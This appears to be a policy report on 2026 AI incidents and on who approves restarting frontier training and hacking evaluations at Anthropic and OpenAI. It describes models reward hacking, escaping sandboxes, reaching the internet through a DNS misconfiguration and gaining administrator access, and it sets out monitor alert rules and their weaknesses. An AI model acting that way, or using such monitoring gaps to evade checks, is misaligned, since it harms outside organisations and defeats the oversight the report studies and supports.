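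In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software while the owners of individual environments tested and repaired them. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and receive a new certification before it could enter another training run.

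The training gate has two features that the August conditions for outside testers lack. The owner's assurance alone was not enough to return a repaired environment to use, and the certification applied to that particular environment. Anthropic does not say who issued the certificates or whether the issuers answered to anyone outside the training organisation.

Alongside the freeze, Anthropic was strengthening security across the company and had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. In August, Anthropic said it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially third-party evaluations. For most high-risk tests, it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

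### Whether sign-off becomes a formality

A common objection to approval steps is that approvers soon stop examining the requests, because they see many, nearly all are harmless, and each refusal delays a colleague. The signature then adds paperwork and gives everyone else a false sense of security.

The training freeze gives this objection some support. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company does not report how many warnings the reviewers dismissed. It suspects that imperfections in its quality control may have contributed to the incidents, but it has not traced any incident to a particular decision.

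An experiment shows how much such mistakes could matter. Researchers deliberately trained a Claude Opus model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated, or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models they tested ever did. The experiment concentrated many bad environments in one training run, so a few wrongly dismissed warnings would presumably do much less damage.

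Even a diligent reviewer can start dismissing warnings when many of them are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so half its warnings are false. The problem is much worse in an evaluation session, where real violations are rarer. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, the person on watch will see about 100 false alarms for each real one.

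Pressure to get on with the work can affect more senior decisions in the same way. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of some exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen before. Staff found that version much more pleasant to use, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

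The freeze is also evidence against the objection, because a pure formality would not have held back a tenth of the environments in use or stopped changes for a month. In February, Anthropic had also thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. Its gates worked when the evidence was strong and the company had set aside time to deal with it, but less well when one reviewer with more work waiting had to judge a single doubtful warning.

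Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning and to work more closely with the owners of environments to make its detection systems more precise. Stricter criteria make a careless dismissal harder, and fewer false alarms give reviewers less reason to assume a warning is false. The second step carries some risk, because the owners want their environments back in use and would help decide what counts as a false alarm. Someone without an interest in the result should check the dismissals.

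METR might be able to do this, although its capacity is limited. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six embedded researchers cannot audit a whole AI laboratory, and he calls the result of such audits "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He says the researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

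That objection is strong against six people trying to read everything, but weaker against a random sample of one kind of decision. If METR drew 300 dismissed warnings at random and found that all of them were false alarms, the 3/n rule would put the rate of wrong dismissals below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Each of the six researchers would read 50. The rule is much more useful here than it was for the sandbox, because a 1% error rate is tolerable in a review of warnings and the sample would contain the reviewers' actual decisions rather than a rehearsal.

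## OpenAI's staged return to testing and training, August to October 2026

OpenAI had more work to restart than Anthropic, because its halt after the Hugging Face breach covered much more than hacking tests. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, which also affected training and ordinary research. The company resumed this work in stages, then halted its most capable models again in September.

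| Date | What stopped or resumed | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | ExploitGym stops, as do frontier-model runs that can execute code or reach the internet | The discovery of the breach |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that falls short of new security controls stops | Evidence that Astra may be a critical hacking risk |
| By 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests are under way after a two-week training pause | Hardened systems and wider monitoring |
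| 28 August | The largest training run restarts | New safety and security requirements |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models stop | A model in training reaches the internet |
| 1 October | Training and internal use resume | Repairs after attacks on OpenAI's own systems by its own agents |

### One workload at a time

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first restored a more limited and secure way of running code. Staff then reviewed each workload (any job on the research computers, such as a training run or a batch of tests) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

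In its August technical report, OpenAI states that ExploitGym was still disabled and that even lower-risk hacking tests were not automatically cleared to return. It let models back only for particular workloads, with restrictions on their environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. Neither document identifies the reviewers. On 7 July, by contrast, the hacking tests had resumed together after one repair to one service. Assessing each workload takes longer but suits the risk better, because a spreadsheet exercise and a hacking test can use the same sandbox but need very different limits.

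OpenAI also required stronger sandboxes for code written by a model and for any software that a model's output could compromise. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or service could not open a route to the internet on its own.

Work with Astra, and all hacking-related work, had to meet the strictest conditions. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused any Astra workloads that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and many were still paused on 18 August.

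Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, but this was weak reassurance because, according to the technical report, another unreleased model from the same family gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. That is a sensible priority, but safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, so some of the more hazardous sessions may have been among the earliest.

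### A small run as evidence for a large one

OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime. OpenAI used them to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence before going further. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

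OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes experiments on the model from around that time. In one, researchers took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, simulated the test environment and placed tempting targets in the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In another, an automated reviewer refused an action Astra had proposed, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

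OpenAI does not say whether these results influenced the restart. They would have given it only limited support, because the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, and further training can change how a model behaves, as it did with the research model behind the July breach. A clean pilot cannot rule out a similar change later in a longer run, so an approver would need to see the tests repeated during training.

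### The 30-minute rule

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the order of events. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern.

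If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who may end the run immediately. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring is compulsory for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It also covers any use of Astra with tools.

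Under this rule, responders who are unsure have to stop the run. On 19 July, they began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five and a half hours after the first alert. If that alert counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause about five hours earlier.

Even if everyone meets both time limits, an hour can pass between the system identifying a problem and the pause. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package reached real systems within about an hour, so the rule needs a second protection that blocks the action itself.

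OpenAI has improved its tools for carrying out a stop. In August, it was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. By November, it had built Control Room, a system that can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each workload to have its own shutdown. Nearly all of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

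The rule could still fail if the three teams disagree. Security staff may want to pause a run while researchers, who may have weeks of work at stake, are convinced the alert is false. The word "conclusively" favours whoever still has doubts. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by stating that any one of the people it pages can pause a run alone.

### Who may stop a run and who may let it return

The technical report includes a plan to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to OpenAI's existing incident plan. The procedure would specify which behaviour staff must escalate, how serious each kind is and which teams must respond. It would also clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve "restoration". Someone would therefore be responsible for approving a restart, whereas OpenAI's account of July does not identify anyone with that responsibility.

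The report does not name those owners, even by job title, or specify the severity levels. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. Until it publishes the results, outsiders will not know why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or whether the new procedure would have changed their advice.

### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model in training bypassed OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access by using a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

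The incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, the date OpenAI gave in its November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, possibly by dropping a zero. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start at 20 September.

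The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted the largest training run under the new requirements. OpenAI had designed its network controls to survive a single compromise, but a configuration mistake was enough to let a model out.

OpenAI responded much better than in July, when agents had been on the internet for more than 11 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. This time it began the halt on the day of the incident and included far more than the run in which the problem appeared, even though the model's access had been brief and limited.

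### Agents sent to break out

OpenAI then tested its research systems for weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in services OpenAI ran. Some of these let agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the developers of the affected programs.

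One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A check against published lists of vulnerabilities would therefore have missed the flaw.

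This red-teaming was itself a hazardous evaluation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that the company used its strongest models for it, so the pause presumably had an exception. Someone had to decide that letting those models try to escape was worth the risk.

OpenAI reports that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This fairly modest assurance doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. Whoever approved the restart was relying on the monitors and the ability to stop a run quickly, as well as on the repaired network.

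An approver would also want to know how many flaws the agents had missed. OpenAI could estimate this by having two teams search independently and comparing their lists, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

a × b / c

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10. If six of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so they have probably missed about four. If only two are the same, the estimated total rises to 60, and the teams have probably missed about 40. Two teams using the same model would find too many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate of missed flaws too low, so the second team should use a different model or human experts.

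### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

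The documentation should argue that the run is safe on three grounds, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment training.** The developer should show that it is not rewarding bad behaviour. Agents and people review the training tasks and repair faulty ones, and the developer tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour to them.
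- **Containment.** Several layers of security should protect both the sandbox and the research systems around it, with repeated red-teaming to find gaps.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

After the training team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims.

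If staff discover something that might invalidate an approved case, such as a new security flaw, they should immediately begin a prepared plan to pause all the affected training. This rule is useful because the approver's evidence can go out of date during a run. After the July outage, it would have given staff reason to ask which other work depended on the same package service.

The individual veto is stronger than any power in OpenAI's account of the July restart, because one doubtful reviewer can stop the run without persuading the others. However, all the reviewers OpenAI lists work for the company, and at least one comes from the part of it that wants the run to succeed. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, including in performance reviews. Those reviews could also have the opposite effect if they depend on getting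 the model finished.

The dissent report may be the most useful part of the process, because it gives somebody the job of finding faults before the leaders decide. Its value depends on how the training team has to respond. If the team only has to reply in writing, it can do so without resolving the objection, so the leaders should have to record why they accepted or rejected each serious objection.

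IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or grade other models. A safety case for one run may therefore depend on what happened in another run.

### Whether the requirement reaches evaluations

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They exclude internal and external deployment. A hacking test on a finished model is not training, so a team could start another session like July's without writing a safety case under these guidelines.

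Under the guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof transcripts of evaluations, which would make a later investigation easier. They should also do a safety analysis before using a model version from a frontier training run to attack the sandbox. This requirement is close to a start authorisation for one kind of dangerous test, and it could apply to all hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

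Research on AI safety cases has mostly left the same gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties its definition of a safety case to deployment. Buhl and colleagues also propose safety cases for development, which they define as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. Neither definition mentions the risk of testing the system.

OpenAI's structure would need some changes to work for an evaluation. In training, a developer can argue that the model is learning to behave well. An approver should give that argument much less weight in a test with reduced safeguards, so the case for starting the test would have to rest almost entirely on containment and monitoring.

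In other ways, a safety case should be easier to write for an evaluation than for a training run. The model stays the same during the evaluation, the tasks are known in advance, and the work has a planned end. Training changes the model, so evidence from the first week of a run may no longer apply in the fourth. If OpenAI can ask for a safety case before a training run, difficulty alone is a poor reason not to ask for one before an evaluation.

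### Who approved the October restart

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Reports in The Tribune, The Straits Times and NDTV do not name the person or body that approved this. The guidelines OpenAI had published three days earlier would have given its research, safety and scientific leaders each a chance to refuse, but OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and may not have followed them for this decision.

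No published evidence shows that outsiders checked the repairs before the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their review was separate from the September red-teaming, so verifying those fixes would not have shown that the newly repaired training environment was secure.

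A limited outside check need not have delayed the restart for long, because OpenAI's agents had already done the difficult part of red-teaming, which is finding the flaws. METR or Redwood could have picked some of the flaws at random and repeated the attacks to see whether they still worked. This would have tested the repairs but not shown whether other flaws remained.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold technical details at first, because software developers need time to release a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. But it could have announced that work had resumed and named the approver without helping an attacker.

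### What the gates cost

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training. If the total stays fixed, the company can do about 17% less monitored work:

1 − 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17

If monitored work accounts for half of a company's computing, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. This is substantial, but the company can plan for it.

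OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, and it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Any training covered by both the two-week pause and the September halt lost 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, about a third. OpenAI has not published figures for the financial cost or the lost research, so outsiders cannot check how large they were.

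Comparing the delay from continuous monitoring with the delay from a pause suggests that monitoring is fairly worthwhile on time alone. Suppose a job consists entirely of monitored inference and would take 55 days without monitoring. The extra 20% adds 11 days, as long as the whole September pause. If monitoring prevented one such pause during every 55 days of work, it would save as much time as it added. Real training also includes work that the 20% does not apply to, so the actual delay would be smaller.

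The same reasoning applies to a check before the start. Suppose that another inspection of the network would take two days and that an escape would lead to an 11-day pause. If the company counts only its own lost time, the inspection is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of an escape by more than 18 percentage points:

2 / 11 ≈ 0.18

A company that expected a smaller reduction would save time on average by skipping the inspection. But this calculation leaves out other organisations, which do not gain from an earlier start and may lose a great deal from an escape. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Someone concerned mainly with the research schedule will therefore tend to ask for too few checks, even if they estimate the company's own risks correctly.

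Competition adds to the pressure. In December, OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It proposed common standards under which every company would have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. Because the requirement would apply to every company, a careful developer would lose less ground by stopping.

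The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. A developer could therefore be the only one able to tell whether its model had reached the point where it needed permission to continue.

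## Who may approve under company frameworks and law

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have not named anyone who approved the tests that went wrong in 2026. As of 1 December 2026, neither the companies' safety frameworks nor the new laws on advanced AI appear to contain a rule about who must approve such tests. The frameworks mostly cover who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The laws require developers to assess risks, protect their models, report serious incidents and, in some places, submit to audits. A developer could apparently meet all these duties and still start a hacking test without asking anyone's permission.

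### OpenAI's chain of decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, is the company's own policy on the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff assess the model and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that the committee could order further safeguards, up to halting a model's release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group may recommend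 approving a deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening protections. The group can therefore ask for another dangerous test, but its stated tasks do not include approving the start of one.

The newer framework has a narrow scope. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the attacking at Hugging Face, so the framework would cover that model only through the internal exception. OpenAI does not list the cases in which that exception applies. The framework also concentrates on very large harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An evaluation that might compromise a few companies' servers falls well short of that, although the framework separately lists a model's evasion of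 its developer's controls as a risk.

One rule in the older framework does affect testing. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But OpenAI learns a model's level largely by evaluating it, so the first hacking test of a new model may take place before anyone knows that the rule applies. OpenAI could avoid this by assuming that every new model is at the Critical level until tests show otherwise. It already does something similar in its risk assessments, where it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

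The newer framework also lists sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections among OpenAI's security measures. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May, two days after agents in its research network reached the internet through the package service. Such a standard does little good unless someone confirms before each session that the environment meets it, and the framework doesn't assign anyone to do this.

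OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version appears to have come out by 1 December. In November, OpenAI described a process with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Training and testing take place in the research stage, so a hacking test can be over before the first review. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which does not commit the company to consulting the group about any particular one.

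OpenAI also introduced a gate for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a compulsory alignment evaluation before the model is used more widely inside the company. OpenAI mentions no approval for starting that evaluation. The individual veto in its safety-case guidelines would come closer to such an approval, but those guidelines apply to training.

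### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on whether a developer has adequate safeguards for a model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, and the company informed its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which set out the dangers its models pose and the protections against them. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a governance body reviews a safety case before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities, and in some cases before large-scale internal use.

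METR's 2025 survey of company policies included both companies and found no common rule on starting an evaluation, though it predates Anthropic's rewrite. Either company may have an unpublished internal procedure. If Anthropic had one before July, that procedure failed to establish whether the test machines were connected to the internet. The conditions Anthropic set in August come closest to a published rule on starting tests, and they involve the company in the decision only when a test needs a live connection.

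### Duties that the laws impose

The law pushes developers towards more testing. The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, both call for developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks and document the results. OpenAI's newer framework is its official framework in California and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. The EU code also requires OpenAI to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that the earlier judgement of acceptable risk no longer holds. None of these requirements affects how safely the developer conducts the tests.

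The security duties deal mainly with theft, whereas in the 2026 incidents the model itself put outsiders at risk. OpenAI lists encryption, access controls and staff screening, which protect an unreleased model from outsiders and disloyal employees.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities under the California and EU rules, and New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty from 1 January 2027. OpenAI wants a further rule requiring developers to notify the victim promptly in writing when a model gets past another organisation's security and reaches its protected systems or confidential information. Lehane proposes it for breaches during development or evaluation. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach directly and given Irregular's customers a stronger reason to search for victims, but the duty would begin only after a test had gone wrong.

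Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028, and Massachusetts was considering audits in September. If an audit measures a developer against its own framework, and that framework doesn't require approval to start an evaluation, the auditor would have no basis for reporting a missing approval. A yearly audit would also come long after most evaluation sessions had ended.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither company mentions promising to seek permission before a test.

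As of 1 December 2026, none of these instruments appears to require permission to start a dangerous evaluation. The evidence is fairly good for California and the EU, because OpenAI wrote its framework to meet their requirements and included no step for obtaining permission. Even in a summary, leaving out such a duty would be conspicuous. The evidence is more indirect for New York and Illinois. OpenAI supported both laws, and Lehane groups them with SB 53 as "common safeguards" and says that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". He would have had little reason to write that if two states were about to require permission for tests.

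SB 53 could still help enforce a requirement for approval before an evaluation starts, because it lets California penalise large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. If OpenAI's framework required a security officer to approve every hacking test with reduced safeguards, the state could penalise the company for skipping that approval. The risk of a penalty may also discourage companies from writing such rules down.

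State authorities can act after an incident even without such a rule. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed common standards that come closer to a permission system, since they would require proof of adequate safeguards at each set level of capability. For the first level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which the approver of a test also needs to know. But the proof would depend on how capable the model had become, so the same proof could allow two very different tests of that model, one on a sealed network and one on the open internet.

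### What the embedded evaluators can see

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of OpenAI's agreements from the evaluators' side.

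| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Time and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow access for one investigation |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended | Early stage |
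| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
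| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to find and correct faults in training | Researchers on site, working mainly for OpenAI's own staff |

METR has by far the strongest position of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Its staff have office space and company hardware, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the least access, such as SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

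The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

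OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

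These limits matter a great deal for start authorisations because the missing information about July concerns what employees knew and decided. Internal messages from 27 June might show why on-call staff let the test run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as its example, but the first phase of its work covers a single training run.

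The arrangements also leave doubts about independence. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays Accenture for its work. It acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors investigate.

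### Reporting on a test and delaying one

None of the published terms lets an embedded evaluator delay or refuse a test. Evaluators can observe, ask questions, complain and publish, and a complaint might delay a session if it reaches someone with authority. Transluce can take a dispute about access, redactions or other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can raise concerns with the committee directly. If Transluce reported a badly prepared test, the committee could presumably intervene, but the agreement does not oblige anyone to hold the test until the committee responds.

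Reports usually come too late to affect a session. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers within four days of the July restart, whereas Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months before completing its assessment. The reports may still help readers prepare better for the next test.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction particularly affects the most hazardous tests, because developers often test such models with the fewest safeguards. The research model from the July breach is one of them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so the board would know about a problem with an internal model even if the public did not.

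METR could have more influence at Anthropic. Its staff have access close to an employee's, so they may see plans for a session before it starts, and Anthropic knows that METR can publish an objection. Anthropic has just promised openness, so it would probably hesitate to go ahead despite a written warning. This influence depends on METR hearing about the session in time, and nothing Anthropic has published about the arrangement obliges it to tell METR beforehand.

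### The case for an outside veto

The main argument for letting an outsider stop a test from starting is that the developer gains from the test while other people bear much of the risk. An outside reviewer who loses nothing when a test starts late has no reason to ask for too few checks. Regulators in nuclear power and finance have legal powers of approval partly for this reason.

A veto would also require the developer to produce evidence before it could start the session and get its results, even if the evaluator rarely refused. At present, an evaluator who wants to know whether a network is sealed must ask for evidence, and the developer decides whether to provide it. Anthropic and Irregular would probably have found their open connection if either had needed to show an outsider a dated test of the network.

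An outsider who reviews several developers could also spot a fault they share. If a reviewer had found the open connection in one company's test at Irregular, that reviewer could have refused to approve the other companies' tests until Irregular closed it. An evaluator who can only publish findings, and who needs a developer's consent to release confidential details, could not have acted as quickly.

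### Four objections

**Speed.** Developers run many tests, and a model changes between them. Suppose that a company starts 15 hazardous sessions a week and that each needs two days of a reviewer's time. A team of six, working five days a week, would have no time for anything else:

15 × 2 = 30 reviewer-days, and 6 × 5 = 30

The team could save most of that time by approving an environment once and then checking only what has changed. If 12 of the 15 sessions reused an approved environment and needed half a day each, the total would fall to 12 reviewer-days:

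12 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 = 12

This would suit routine tests, but the rules would need an exception for urgent work on a fully sealed network, such as reproducing an attack that is still under way. Delay also reduces safety when it leaves a developer ignorant of what its model can do. A reviewer who is blamed for accidents, but not for what the developer fails to learn, may refuse too often.

The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The concern is serious when an evaluator studies how a developer trains its models, but approving the start of a test requires much less access. The reviewer needs to see the permitted connections, the results of attempts to escape the sandbox, the list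 of targets and the names of those who can stop the session. METR's staff cannot see the design of Anthropic's models and would not need to for this purpose. A list of unrepaired flaws in a sandbox is also sensitive, but it would be most useful to an attacker, and the developer can have the reviewer read it on the premises.

Few people outside the companies understand these tests, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell disputes Anthropic's comparison of its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. A rule against working at two laboratories would make the shortage of experts worse. The best-qualified organisations also run dangerous tests themselves, so someone else would need to approve those tests. The shortage is a strong argument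 against requiring outside approval for every evaluation, but a weaker one against requiring it for hacking tests with reduced safeguards, especially since much of the checking is ordinary network security, which many more people can do.

**Blurred responsibility.** If an outsider signs, the developer may check less carefully and blame the outsider afterwards. The possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the developer's own check misses 10% of dangerous faults and an outside check misses 20%. If the two miss faults independently, together they miss only 2%:

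0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Now suppose that the developer relaxes because it expects the outsider to find any problems. If its own check comes to miss 60% of faults, the two together miss 12%, which is worse than the developer managed alone:

0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

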